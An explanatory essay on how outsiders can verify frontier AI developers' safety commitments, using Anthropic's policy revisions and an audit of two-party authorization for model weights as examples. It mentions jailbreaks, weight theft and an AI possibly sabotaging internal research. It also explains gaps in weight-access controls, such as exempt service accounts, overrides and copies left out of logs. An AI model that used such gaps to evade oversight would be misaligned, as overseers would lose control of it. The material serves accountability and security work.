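# Verifying AI safeguards: prescribed measures compared with outcome standards

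## What is the difference between requiring a safeguard and requiring a result?

A few companies build frontier AI systems, the most capable general-purpose models of their day. These companies and many governments worry that such a model could coach a novice through making a biological weapon or help criminals break into computer networks. They usually respond with a promise or a legal duty that the developer will protect a model once it can do such things. The drafter can require a specific safeguard, such as having two employees approve every access to the model's weights. Weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone with a copy can run the model without the developer's protections. Or the drafter can require a result, such as that no criminal group can steal the weights, and let the developer choose how to achieve it. Regulators of meat plants, railways and nuclear reactors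 have faced the same choice for decades. The choice determines what people outside the company would have to examine to tell whether the developer complied.

### Frontier safety frameworks and if-then commitments

A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy on which model capabilities trigger which protections. It is built from if-then commitments, which the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank on international affairs, described in a 2024 primer. If a model has capability X, the developer must delay deployment or further development until protections Y are in place. By then, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had each published such a framework, and sixteen companies had announced that they intended to have one by the 2025 AI summit in France.

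In the primer's example, the "if" is a tripwire, crossed when the model can advise a malicious person so well that he has a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophic weapon. The notes give rough figures for this, perhaps a chance of success above 10 percent for someone with $50,000, six months and a college education but no deep expertise. The "then" is that the developer may deploy the model only where a determined person would reliably fail to get such advice out of it, and may store it only where a terrorist group would be highly unlikely to obtain the weights. A developer that cannot manage this should not deploy or even store the model. Either protection alone would achieve little, because users can jailbreak a model by finding patterns of dialogue that get around its training to refuse, and anyone who holds the weights can remove that training.

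Both of those duties are results. The primer also describes measures a developer might use to meet them, such as training the model to refuse, using AI to monitor requests, and trying to remove dangerous knowledge from the model. For the weights, it points to security guidelines from the research organisation RAND and warns that one weak link can dramatically worsen security overall. A single commitment can therefore hold both kinds of requirement, and a developer could adopt every measure on the list and still have the weights stolen.

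### Three kinds of requirement

In *Management-Based Regulation*, Coglianese and Lazer (2003) sort rules by whether the regulator intervenes when a firm plans, when it acts, or when its actions affect other people. At the acting stage, the regulator specifies a technology or a step to follow. The AI equivalent is a *prescribed safeguard*, a named measure that a developer must have in place. At the output stage, the regulator sets an *outcome standard* (regulation scholars say "performance standard"), which specifies an effect that the firm must achieve or avoid and leaves the means up to the firm. At the planning stage, the regulator can impose a *management-based requirement*, a duty to plan, document and review one's own risk controls that specifies neither the measure nor the result.

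Food safety offers an example of a management-based requirement. In 1996 the US Department of Agriculture required meat and poultry plants to adopt a planning system called HACCP (hazard analysis and critical control points). Each plant charts its stages of production, identifies what could contaminate the food at each stage, and finds the points where it can control the hazard. For each point it sets a limit, decides how often to check it, and writes down what it will do after a breach. The department does not choose the limits or the equipment. Coglianese and Lazer argue that this approach can work well where firms differ greatly and regulators find the results hard to monitor. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), a paper on AI in public services, cites Coglianese and Crum for the similar view that AI's varied uses and risks favour active management by developers and users, with regulators who have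 the capacity to keep scrutinising them. A law that requires a developer to write and follow a safety framework is a management-based requirement, whatever the framework contains.

People often mix these labels up. The National Academies' *Conceptual Framework for Regulatory Design*, a chapter of a 2018 report on safety rules for high-hazard industries, lists "performance-based regulation" as a common name both for limits on measured outputs and for duties to run a management programme. In the same report, the National Academies suggest that the two share a name because both leave firms a good deal of freedom. For an outsider they are very different, because a company can follow its own plan exactly without showing that its model weights are safe.

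*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024), a chapter on regulating frontier AI, gives an everyday example. A motorway speed limit of 70 miles per hour is a rule. Drivers know in advance what they may do, and a speed camera can check it. "Drive at a reasonable speed" is a principle, which drivers have to interpret and the authorities judge case by case. For model weights, requiring two-party authorization, which prevents anyone from reaching a protected asset without a second person's approval, is like setting the speed limit. A requirement that the weights be safe from criminal groups works like the principle, since it leaves room for interpretation.

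The parallel is useful but loose, because "reasonable speed" still tells drivers how to behave, only vaguely. A real outcome standard for driving would be something like "cause no crash". Schuett and colleagues group performance-based, outcome-based and management-based regulation under principles because all three are less specific than rules, though they note that some scholars see differences of substance. But how specific a requirement is and whether it concerns conduct or consequences are separate questions, and they affect checking in different ways. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026), a legal analysis, keeps them apart. It says that an outcome-based rule calls for only one judgement, whether the outcome has been achieved, and that the test is the same for an AI decision as for a human one. A standard such as reasonable care is harder to apply to AI, since judges apply it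 by imagining what another person would have done, and most activities have no agreed metrics for doing the same with a machine. The point about outcomes holds well for a crash, which everybody can see, but less well for the theft of model weights. A year without a known theft could mean that security was excellent, that nobody tried, or that a thief went unnoticed.

### Loose and tight, near and far

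Either kind of requirement can be loose or tight. *Performance-Based Regulation* (Coglianese, Nash and Olmstead, 2002), which summarises a workshop of academics and officials from a dozen US government agencies, gives the example of vegetation beside railway track. A regulator can require that it "does not become a fire hazard or obstruct visibility", or that it "remains at least three feet away". Both are outcome standards, since neither tells the railway how to cut the bushes. An inspector has to use judgement to check the loose standard but can check the tight one by measuring.

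Requirements for measures and management duties also range from loose to tight. The example wordings below concern model weights and do not come from any framework or law.

| | Loose wording | Tight wording |
|---|---|---|
| Prescribed safeguard | Restrict access to the weights appropriately | Two people from different teams approve each access, and a log records both names |
| Outcome standard | The weights are safe from criminal groups | A hired attack team with a stated budget and eight weeks fails to copy the weights |
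| Management-based requirement | Maintain a plan for protecting the weights | Review the plan every six months against a fixed list of threats and record each change |

Standards also differ in how directly they target the harm that prompted them. One workshop participant coined the term "trans-performance standards" for those that aim at an ultimate social objective, such as water quality, where a narrower standard would limit what a factory discharges. In aviation, a duty to prevent injuries from crashes leaves an airline or manufacturer far more discretion than a duty to give aircraft enough engine power to reach cruising altitude quickly, which covers only one of the many things that can go wrong. According to the National Academies, how directly a standard targets the harm affects how many rules a regulator needs, how much it must know about the causes of the problem, and how well it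 can monitor compliance. There are hundreds of American car safety rules because each covers a single contributor to crashes, such as lighting or braking. For fuel economy, the agency that writes them sets an average for each manufacturer's whole fleet and does not regulate the weight or engine of each car.

Tightness and distance tend to increase together, which makes it hard to write a standard that is both easy to check and worth checking. In the table, the tight outcome standard is much easier to verify than the loose one, but it covers only one attack team over eight weeks. It does not cover a criminal group that is more patient or has a friend on the staff. The railway standard has the same problem, because a bush three feet from the track can still catch fire.

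Coglianese and colleagues report a workshop's view that pure performance standards and pure design standards (their name for prescribed measures) are best seen as two ends of a spectrum, ordered by how much discretion the regulated firm keeps. Most rules fall somewhere between, and some performance standards leave hardly any discretion. Examples are a performance standard for a single pump in an industrial process, and a required level of safety at a nuclear plant when the regulator also dictates the modelling method the operator must use to demonstrate it. Regulators can also deliberately combine the two kinds, for example by prescribing a technology and letting firms opt out if they prove equal performance.

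### What rules and principles are supposed to be good at

Schuett and colleagues describe a trade-off between specific rules and broad principles that many people in AI policy would accept. Rules give developers more certainty about what the law requires. Regulators usually find them cheaper to enforce, because they need not decide every case afresh, and easier to verify, because they only have to check whether the firm did what the rule prescribes. But rules for a new technology go out of date and need frequent revision. They can also encourage outright gaming or box-ticking, in which a firm meets the letter of a requirement without achieving its purpose. Principles stay relevant for longer, and legislators can write them before anyone knows which behaviour is adequate. However, they provide less certainty, cost more to enforce, and blur responsibility somewhat, because firms must work out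 part of what safety requires. Firms may then do too much or too little, depending on their appetite for risk.

These claims still need testing. The chapter adapts them from Decker's 2018 research paper for the British government, and they concern regulation in general. Evidence was also thin in 2002. Participants in the workshop that Coglianese and colleagues describe generally acknowledged that few studies had measured how well performance standards work, especially compared with other instruments. Several also questioned how much comfort prescriptive rules should give, since nobody may ever have examined how much safety the prescribed measure delivers. In that case, an inspector can easily verify compliance but learns little about safety.

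Two of the chapter's examples do not fit the scheme neatly. Schuett and colleagues cite the Volkswagen emissions scandal as a stark case of firms gaming rules, but a limit on exhaust emissions is an outcome standard in Coglianese and Lazer's sense, and a tight one. The scandal suggests that a firm can game any requirement whose test it can anticipate. The other example is American nuclear regulation, where detailed requirements did not prevent the Three Mile Island accident and people still found them too burdensome. From the 1990s the regulator moved towards principles. This supports the worry about specific rules, but it is the opposite of the path Schuett and colleagues recommend for frontier AI, which starts with principles under close oversight and becomes more rule-based as regulators build capacity and good practice settles. They state the assumptions behind this recommendation, among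 others that many safety practices are still nascent, that developers' incentives do not match the public interest, and that regulators are better placed to assess a company's practices than to set detailed rules. The case for starting with principles would be much weaker if regulators also turned out to be poor at assessing practices.

### Four things to check, and who can check them

"Easier to verify" can refer to at least four questions: whether a measure exists (*presence*), works day to day (*operation*), applies everywhere it should (*coverage*), and prevents the harm (*effect*). At the meat plant, an inspector needs different evidence for each question. An inspector who reads the HACCP plan learns that the plant has one. The monitoring records are evidence of operation, and comparing the plant's flow chart with the actual production line gives evidence of coverage. To check effect,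 the inspector has to test the meat. Coglianese and Lazer note that the department's inspectors may take their own samples as well as review the plan and the records.

Few people outside an AI company have anything like that access. The public sees only what the developer chooses or is required to publish. An auditor under contract sees what the contract allows, and the developer usually pays. A regulator can demand what the law allows, provided its staff know what to ask for. According to the Carnegie Endowment primer, the long-run success of if-then commitments will probably depend on qualified external auditors and the backing of regulation.

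Even for two-party authorization, which looks easy to check, these questions can have different answers. The safeguard is present if a written policy requires it and a software setting refuses a lone request. To learn whether it operates, someone has to read the logs and find out whether the second person reviews requests or approves them all by reflex. Coverage depends on where the copies are, since a control on the main store does not protect a backup or a research server, or stop an administrator who can switch it off. Effect is harder still to establish, because two employees can collude and an intruder may find a software flaw that bypasses the approval step. A developer can truthfully report that it has two-party authorization even when its coverage and effect are poor, so a member of the public who reads that report learns only that the safeguard is present.

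## How are current commitments worded, and could an outsider recognise a breach?

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first frontier safety framework in September 2023. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, reports that eleven other companies have since adopted similar frameworks. Whether an outsider could recognise a breach depends first on how the company worded its commitments. Anthropic keeps the old versions of its policy online and logs the changes, so a reader can see how its commitments have moved between naming measures and naming results.

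### Laws that hold developers to their own words

Governments have begun to build on these documents. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework describing how they manage catastrophic risk, including risk from models they use only internally. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) note in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that the state can fine a developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, although it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. SB 53 is therefore a management-based requirement with a penalty attached, and the developer largely decides how demanding it is. Developers have a legal incentive to word their frameworks loosely, because loose wording is harder to enforce. Someone would have to persuade a court that, for example, the restrictions on access to the weights were not appropriate.

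Under the European Union's AI Act, developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk can demonstrate compliance with their duties by signing a Code of Practice. Signatories must give the EU AI Office a framework that meets the Code's risk-management criteria. The developer writes the framework, but the regulator can compare it with criteria the developer did not choose. In California the public can read the framework, which helps outsiders hold a company to it as far as its wording allows.

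The framework a company is known for may not be the one that legally binds it. Anthropic describes its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since 8 July 2026, as voluntary. It says there that it addresses the requirements of laws such as SB 53 in separate documents, and Williams and Freund point to one of these, a Frontier Compliance Framework. An outsider who showed that Anthropic had broken its Responsible Scaling Policy would still have to show that it had broken a legal duty.

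### Measures and results in the 2023 policy

Anthropic (2023) based its scheme loosely on the US government's biosafety levels for handling dangerous biological materials. Each AI Safety Level (ASL) pairs a set of model capabilities with the protections they require. ASL-2 covered models available at the time, such as Claude 2. ASL-3 covered models that would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, or that showed early signs of being able to replicate on their own. Anthropic committed to pause scaling or delay deployment whenever it could not provide the protections required for its models' level.

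Anthropic's ASL-3 protections already mixed prescribed measures with outcome standards. Some entries prescribed measures, such as "internal compartmentalization for training techniques", automated detection of misuse, and maximum response times for jailbreaks. The main security entry set an outcome, requiring that "non-state attackers are unlikely to be able to steal model weights" and that states could steal them only at significant expense. Anthropic also distinguished a promise to run a test from a promise to pass it. It wrote that the higher levels might require proof that red-teamers, people who try to defeat a protection, could not get the model to help cause a catastrophe, "as opposed to merely a commitment to perform red-teaming".

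Members of the public could check a few of these promises. Anthropic undertook to publish a model card, a document on a model's abilities and limits, for each significant new model, and to give users a clear way to report dangerous outputs. Anyone could see whether the card and the reporting channel existed. Outsiders could not check whether Anthropic kept its ASL-2 commitment to limit access to the weights to staff whose jobs required it.

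The 2023 policy also included numbers, mostly for testing dangerous capabilities rather than for protections. A model counted as ASL-3 on autonomy if it succeeded at half of a listed set of tasks. Anthropic had to run its evaluations at least every three months and leave a sixfold safety buffer, so that a model being scaled up would not pass a threshold between tests.

These details made breaches easy to recognise, at least for someone with access to the records. When Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy, it found four places where it had not followed the exact wording, which it lists on its page of policy updates (Anthropic, 2026). The latest evaluations had finished three days late. The company had replaced the placeholder autonomy tasks without updating the policy, although an ambiguous passage could be read to require an update. Some evaluations lacked basic techniques for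 drawing out a model's full ability, such as prompting it to reason step by step. In one domain, the tests had not been designed to establish the sixfold buffer.

Anthropic judged that none of this posed more than minimal risk, but concluded that it needed to track compliance better and that its policy needed more flexibility. The next version of the policy extended the testing interval to six months. The company's argument for flexibility is reasonable, since by its account the three extra days produced better evaluations. But a deadline is useful to outsiders because they can tell when a company has missed it without first deciding how much the delay matters, and with a looser deadline Anthropic would have had less to report.

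### The change of 2024

Version 2.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) took effect on 15 October 2024. According to the company's change log, Anthropic rewrote the ASL-3 safeguards to be "less prescriptive and more outcome-focused". It replaced detailed operational and technical safeguards with overall standards and requirements for showing that the company had met them. Anthropic said it wanted room to adapt because its understanding of risks and safeguards was still improving.

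Anthropic loosened its testing rules at the same time. It had fixed the computing power for drawing out a model's abilities at 1 percent, but replaced that rule with a general duty to match the efforts of likely adversaries. It also replaced the sixfold buffer with informal estimates. Instead of running tests chosen in advance, it would make an affirmative case that a model was far enough from a threshold. This last change helps outsiders because it puts the burden of proof on Anthropic, which must treat a model as having crossed the threshold if it cannot show that the model is safely below it.

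The ASL-3 standards in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) are an example of the new style. For security, the company's measures must make it "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". The listed attackers include criminal hackers, terrorist organisations, corporate spies and Anthropic's own employees. The standard excludes state programmes that specifically target the company, as well as roughly ten non-state groups with the resources of a state. For deployment, the measures must be "robust to persistent attempts to misuse the capability in question". Red-teaming must show that realistic attackers are "highly unlikely to be able to consistently elicit" information that would greatly help them cause a catastrophe.

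The list of attackers is fairly precise, enough for an outsider to decide whether a particular theft counted against the company. The wording on the degree of protection is much vaguer. "Highly", "most", "persistent" and "consistently" all need a number or a test before two people can agree on whether the company has met the standard. Anthropic acknowledges in a footnote that the policy does not fix the number of hours, the level of access or the pass mark for red-teaming. It correctly explains that a sensible pass mark depends on how quickly the company can spot and repair a jailbreak. But an outside team that broke the protections in, say, forty hours could not tell from the policy whether Anthropic had failed.

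Several of the criteria Anthropic must satisfy to meet the standards describe activities, such as mapping threats, building access controls and planning audits, rather than results. In one of them, Anthropic says it expects adequate security to require "roughly 5-10% of employees being dedicated to security" and related work. A regulator with a staff list could check that figure, though it is phrased as an expectation and not a duty. The company then makes its case in a Safeguards Report, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, decide whether it is good enough.

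Anthropic published named measures, but not in the policy. Its update page from October 2024 describes planned ASL-3 controls, including approval by several people for access to the weights, a hardware key and a written justification for each request, and fake model weights to trap intruders. Anthropic calls these descriptions "non-binding". In May 2025 it announced that it had switched on more than 100 security controls, among them two-party authorization for access to the weights. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes how Anthropic implemented the standards, which it first applied to a released model with Claude Opus 4. Outsiders could therefore read about both specific measures and a binding standard, but in different documents. Removing one of the controls would not by itself show a breach, because Anthropic had promised a level of protection and could argue that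 the remaining controls provided it.

### Version 3 and its successors

Anthropic rewrote its scheme in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026. In the post announcing it, Anthropic (2026) explains that its capability thresholds had turned out to be far more ambiguous than it expected. In biology, for example, its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But passing those tests did not show that the risk was high, and a long laboratory trial it supported had not settled the question. Two weeks earlier, Anthropic had judged that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross its threshold for research automation, but said that ruling it out required "assessments that are more subjective than we would like".

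This matters for any if-then commitment, because the developer has to provide the protections only once a model crosses the threshold. To prove a breach, an outsider has to show both that the model crossed it and that the protections fell short. When the developer itself is unsure whether the model crossed the threshold, outside critics with less information will find it very hard to show that it did. Williams and Freund add that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare a threshold crossed, since doing so could trigger costly measures or a pause.

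Anthropic also argues that if it paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. The new policy accordingly separates what the company plans to do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic recommends that developers make a "strong argument" that their systems will not make catastrophe significantly more likely. For the more dangerous capabilities, it also recommends security roughly in line with a RAND level meant to stop state-backed thieves. It writes that it cannot commit to following these recommendations on its own.

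The company also gave up the language that had implied a pause. Williams and Freund note that the 2023 version allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival close to causing a global catastrophe. The second version widened the exception to cover a rival that was about to pass a threshold without equivalent protections. So the pause had always been conditional, yet many readers took it as binding, and Williams and Freund say that Anthropic failed to correct them. They were at first rather negative about the rewrite but came to view it more favourably, particularly because it introduced regular public reports on risk and a public list of safety goals. On balance they also think it better to be honest about constraints than to keep a promise that the company would not follow in practice. Outsiders still lose something, because under the old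 wording a company that released a dangerous model without adequate protections would have had to invoke an exception and defend it, whereas now it can report publicly that the risk is high and explain why it went ahead.

An appendix still contains a conditional commitment to pause. If Anthropic has clear evidence that it alone will soon have a "highly capable" model, it will require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained and will delay work as needed. The commitment lasts until the company no longer believes it has a significant lead. Outsiders can observe a release, but they would have to guess what the company's leaders believed about their rivals at the time.

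Some parts of the current text are still quite definite. For models that could help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic commits to keeping classifiers, separate models that screen inputs and outputs, "at least as robust as our initial Constitutional Classifiers". Unusually, this both specifies a kind of safeguard and sets a minimum standard by comparison with an earlier version. A tester could run the same attacks against the old and new systems and count the successes, but would need Anthropic's help because the company holds the old system.

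Anthropic's policy also requires it to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, covering all its public models and some internal ones, that describes its protections and the remaining risk. The company commits either to keep its practices in line with those descriptions or to "track and report noteworthy changes and deviations". So if Anthropic described two-party authorization in one report and later permanently dropped it, it would comply by disclosing this in the next report, provided it had made a strong attempt to keep the change from significantly raising the risk. Dropping it without disclosure would be a breach that staff could notice but the public could not.

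Another document, the Frontier Safety Roadmap, lists goals for improving protections. Some are outcomes, such as Anthropic's own red-teaming finding jailbreaks better than all the participants in its bug bounty combined. Anthropic says the goals are "not hard commitments", so missing one is not a breach, but it promises to report whether it met them. In April 2026 it reported that it had achieved two, which were to launch a set of ambitious security research projects and to complete an internal report on data retention. These goals were activities rather than outcomes, and Anthropic itself judged whether it had met them.

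The following clauses come from versions 1.0, 2.2 and 3.4, and the last column assumes that nobody leaks anything.

| Version | Words | Kind of requirement | Who could recognise a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (2023) | "Publish model cards for significant new models" | Prescribed, fairly tight | Anyone |
| 1.0 (2023) | "maximum jailbreak response times" | Prescribed, tight once someone sets the time | Staff, or an auditor with the incident log |
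| 2.2 (2025) | "roughly 5-10% of employees being dedicated to security" | Prescribed, but only an expectation | Staff, or a regulator with a staff list |
| 2.2 (2025) | "highly protected against most attackers' attempts" | Outcome, loose | Nobody for certain, even after a theft |
| 3.4 (2026) | "publish a Risk Report every 3-6 months" | Management-based, tight | Anyone with a calendar |
| 3.4 (2026) | "at least as robust as our initial Constitutional Classifiers" | Outcome, relative to an old system | A tester with access to both systems |

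Both clauses that anyone can check are promises to publish something. A member of the public can confirm that a report came out on time, but must then judge its contents. Anthropic has taken some steps to help with that. It must disclose that each redaction exists, and it shares the full report with at least 200 employees, who can object if the public version misleads. External experts must review a report that covers a highly capable model and has significant redactions, but Anthropic's own officers, its board or its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the board, decide whether those conditions hold. Since April 2026 the Trust has also been able to request a review of any report. Williams and Freund welcome the reports but conclude that the company is still in effect "grading its own homework".

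### Twelve frameworks against 65 criteria

Anthropic's text is more detailed than most. Stelling and colleagues, who worked at SaferAI, scored the frameworks of twelve companies against 65 weighted criteria. The criteria come from a risk-management scheme that borrows from aviation, nuclear power and banking, and are grouped under identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the whole process. For each of the 780 pairs of company and criterion, they recorded a score, quotations from the framework, their reasoning and a suggested improvement. Other researchers can therefore check the same sentences and dispute a score.

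Anthropic scored highest, at 34 percent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 percent. The median was 18 percent. A company that combined the best practices of all twelve would have scored 54 percent, so most could have improved substantially by copying their rivals. The gap was widest for governance, where the combined best practices scored 75 percent and the median company scored 20 percent. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies can borrow governance practices from other industries, while methods for analysing the risks of frontier AI are still being developed.

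Every company in the study scored below 25 percent on stating how much risk it would accept. Thresholds often rest on adjectives such as "severe" or "acceptable", with no measurable condition. For weighty decisions, such as whether to pause development, most companies use phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate", and it is often unclear who has the final say. A company that says it "may consider" pausing can continue without breaching its commitment. Several companies measure their risk against that of competitors, so their standard falls if everybody's does. Companies also tend to promise future protections without specifying them, which leaves nothing to inspect until the danger has arrived.

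The frameworks offer little independent checking to make up for this. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit, and the median score for having a senior executive dedicated to risk was also zero. Anthropic scored 75 percent on that criterion, and only three others, G42, Cohere and Microsoft, mentioned a related role.

Even Anthropic's provision for outside checking is limited. About once a year it commissions a third party to review whether it kept the policy's main procedural commitments. The policy states that the review "will focus on procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". The reviewer could find that a Risk Report reached the board as promised, or that the company investigated a complaint from staff, but would not be asked to judge whether the classifiers stop people from getting help with a weapon. This division has some merit, because procedural questions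 tend to have definite answers, and a reviewer who sticks to them is less likely to be drawn into a dispute over what "strong argument" means. But readers who see only that Anthropic passed an external review could easily assume that the review assessed whether the safeguards work.

Companies with low scores are not necessarily careless. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that they assessed what the frameworks contain, which may differ from what companies do, and that they scored whether a commitment was present, not how good it was. They also made subjective judgements and measured a young field against industries with decades of practice. The 2025 scores don't cover Anthropic's version 3. The study does establish fairly well that the frameworks give outsiders few specifics to check companies against. It concludes that companies can use current frameworks to work out their own risk management,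 but that the frameworks serve external accountability poorly. This is a problem for lawmakers who have adopted them to provide that accountability.

### Who counts as an insider?

In May 2025, Anthropic faced a dispute over a footnote in its policy. Version 2.1, in effect from the end of March, listed employees among the attackers that ASL-3 security had to withstand. In footnote 11, Anthropic said it would mitigate "most insider risk" but considered "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" out of scope. Version 2.2, in effect from 14 May, still listed employees in the main text, but in the footnote Anthropic now promised to mitigate only "basic insider risk" and excluded "sophisticated or state-compromised insiders". About a week later, Anthropic announced that it had activated ASL-3 protections and released Claude Opus 4.

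The word "or" widened the exclusion. The earlier footnote excluded only people who were both highly sophisticated and compromised by a state, while the later one excluded anybody in either category. The later footnote also defined a sophisticated insider by access rather than skill, as someone who has standing access to "systems that process model weights" or can ask for temporary access, and a basic insider as an employee without such access. A highly skilled hacker in the accounts department would therefore count as a basic insider, even though a junior engineer who may ask for an hour's access would count as sophisticated.

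Anthropic called the change a "minor revision" and explained it in the change log. It argued that the chemical and biological danger at this level comes from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which is more likely to result from a widely shared jailbreak than from theft. It added that relatively few employees could steal the weights, so excluding them made little difference to the risk. For models that automate research, it said the main danger was that the AI itself might sabotage work inside the company.

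Critics doubted that the change was minor. The policy does not specify how many employees can request access, or what counts as a system that processes model weights, so the exclusion might cover a large share of the technical staff. Criminal groups were still in scope, and they often break in by taking over an employee's account. Critics also pointed out that the ASL-3 standard had to protect every model up to the next threshold, including models far more valuable to a thief than Opus 4. They noted that the change also made the standard harder to verify. An engineer can judge security by asking how easily he could steal the weights himself, but once the standard excludes him, his answer is no longer evidence that the company has failed to meet it.

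The timing raised the suspicion that Anthropic had not met the old wording when it decided that Opus 4 needed ASL-3 protection, and had changed the wording to fit. The public texts don't show whether this is true. The company may have met the old standard with temporary measures that were too burdensome to keep, and revised the footnote for the future. An investigator would need the date of the decision on Opus 4, the controls in force that day, and the list of people who could request access. Anthropic is not required to publish any of these. The redline of the two versions showed outsiders exactly which promise had changed, which is more than most of the twelve companies would offer, but it did not show whether Anthropic had kept the promise while it was in force.

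Two-party authorization is meant to stop a single employee from taking the weights, a protection the new footnote no longer required. Anthropic named it as one of the controls it had in place that same month. The company may well have had real protection against some of the people the footnote excluded, and an auditor could have checked that control without settling what "sophisticated" means.

### A promise to define the tests in advance

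The other dispute concerned Anthropic's 2023 promise to define ASL-4 before it first trained an ASL-3 model, so that the next set of warning signs would always be ready in time. In the table of levels, the row for ASL-4 reads "Capabilities and warning sign evaluations defined before training ASL-3 models". Anthropic dropped the commitment in version 2.1, on 31 March 2025. *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, an article in the online newsletter Obsolete, drew attention to the change.

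Anthropic's spokesperson pointed to the past versions on its website, which include descriptions of major changes. Obsolete replied that the main version history did not mention the abandoned promise, although a linked document showing the edits did. The 31 March entry on Anthropic's update page does omit it, while mentioning new thresholds and a general commitment to reconsider them whenever safeguards are upgraded. In the policy's own change log, Anthropic says it "decided not to maintain" the promise, explaining that thresholds do not naturally fall into levels and that keeping the promise would therefore add needless complexity.

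After the article appeared, Anthropic told Obsolete that the company's policy did define capability thresholds for ASL-4. This is correct: version 2.2, for example, has one for models that could substantially help the weapons programme of a moderately resourced state. But the 2023 promise also covered evaluations, the tests that would show a model approaching such a threshold, and Obsolete found that the current policy did not include them. Under the 2023 wording, defining thresholds did not fulfil the promise to define evaluations.

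It is harder to tell whether Anthropic broke the promise before withdrawing it, because the promise fell due when the company continued training a model past the point that triggered ASL-3 evaluations, and outsiders could not observe that moment. Still, the wording was definite enough for a journalist to compare two versions of the policy and show what had been removed. This would not have been possible if Anthropic had promised in 2023 only to "prepare appropriately" for ASL-4.

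## What can an outsider check about a named safeguard?

A journalist who compares two versions of a policy can show that a company dropped a promise, but not whether the company was keeping it. An auditor with access to the company's systems can find out much more, and a named measure gives the auditor something definite to look for. If a developer has promised two-party authorization for its model weights, for example, the auditor can check whether its systems require two people to approve access.

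### Auditing two-party authorization

An auditor would start with the written policy, because it determines what counts as a breach. The policy should identify which files are weights, who may approve a request, and how long an approval lasts. If each approval gives access to the weights for ninety days, a second person is needed only on the first day. The auditor would also check whether employees can approve their own manager's requests, because most people are reluctant to refuse their boss.

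The auditor should next inspect the storage system setting that enforces the rule. They should read it on the live system, because a screenshot may be old or come from a test copy. They should also find out who can edit it, since anyone who can switch the rule off can reach the weights alone.

Settings can also change after the auditor leaves. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose in *Frontier AI Auditing* that independent auditors use non-public information to verify developers' safety and security claims. They warn that an accurate conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, so they want auditors to state the assumptions behind each finding and the finding to lapse when those assumptions no longer hold. They also recommend automated monitoring of things that change quickly, such as system configurations. For two-party authorization, the monitoring could simply alert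 the auditor whenever somebody edits the rule.

The auditor then requests the weights without an approver, using an account with the same rights as an ordinary researcher's. The system should refuse. The auditor might also try to approve the request from a second account, reuse an old approval, or reach the same files through a backup tool. Each refusal is good evidence that the system blocked that route on that day, but not that it blocks other routes or will keep blocking this one. The auditor can also test the approvers by submitting requests with weak reasons and counting how many they approve.

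### What 59 clean records show

The access log records who opened the weights, when, and who approved. Suppose it holds 10,000 accesses from the past year. A program can check all of them for a missing approver, but a person has to judge whether the stated reason made sense or whether the approver looked at the request before approving it, so the auditor investigates a random sample.

If a share p of accesses broke the rule, n randomly drawn records will all be clean with probability (1 − p)^n. For example, if 5 percent of accesses broke the rule, 59 records would all be clean with probability 0.95^59, or about 4.8 percent. An auditor who finds 59 clean records can therefore be 95 percent confident that fewer than 5 percent of accesses broke the rule. The number of clean records needed for this level of confidence is roughly 3/p, so it takes 299 to rule out a breach rate of 1 percent and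 2,995 to rule out 0.1 percent.

The calculation is valid only if the auditor draws records at random from the whole log. If the company chooses the records, or supplies only its quietest month, 59 clean records are very weak evidence.

Even a true random sample could leave many improper accesses undetected. A breach rate of 5 percent would mean 500 among the 10,000. That may be tolerable for expense claims, where a few errors cost little, but a thief needs to copy the weights only once. If exactly one access in the log was improper, a sample of 59 would have about a 0.6 percent chance of including it, and the auditor would have to examine 9,500 records for a 95 percent chance. Sampling is therefore better suited to checking whether staff habitually follow the rule than to catching a single theft.

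The formula also applies to the feeble requests. If the approvers refuse all ten, the auditor can rule out only an approval rate above about 26 percent for such requests. Few companies would tolerate enough decoys to lower that figure much, because staff soon learn to expect them.

### What the sample misses

Sampling the access log tests only the accesses that were logged. Financial auditors test records in two directions. They pick an entry and look for the event behind it, and they also pick an event and look for its entry, because accurate books can still leave things out. To run the second test on file access, an auditor needs a separate record, such as the storage system's own count of file reads or the network team's data on large outgoing transfers. The auditor would pick reads from that record and look for the matching approvals. This is convincing only if different people control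 the two records, since an administrator who can edit both can make them agree.

Other copies of the weights are harder to account for. A model that serves customers is in the memory of every server that runs it. There are also backups, snapshots from earlier in training, compressed versions, and sometimes copies at a cloud provider. The auditor can ask for an inventory and then scan the company's storage for unlisted files of the right size. This may turn up forgotten copies, but the auditor cannot show that there are none in places nobody thought to scan. Ruling out serious deception by the company would require a level of assurance that Brundage and colleagues consider not yet feasible.

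The auditor should also ask for a list of exemptions, which can be longer than the developer expects. Training and serving software reads the weights too often for people to approve each read, so the developer has to exempt the accounts it runs under. An engineer who can change that software can then have it copy the weights without anyone's approval. The auditor therefore has to check whether changes to the code also need a second reviewer, which is a separate control with its own log and exemptions.

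Most companies will also want an emergency override, so that one engineer can get in when the service is down and no approver is available. This is reasonable if overrides are rare and somebody reviews each one the next day. If staff used the override forty times last year, it has become a routine way to get access. A company could also record overrides in a separate file and truthfully give the auditor a complete log of two-party requests that shows no violations.

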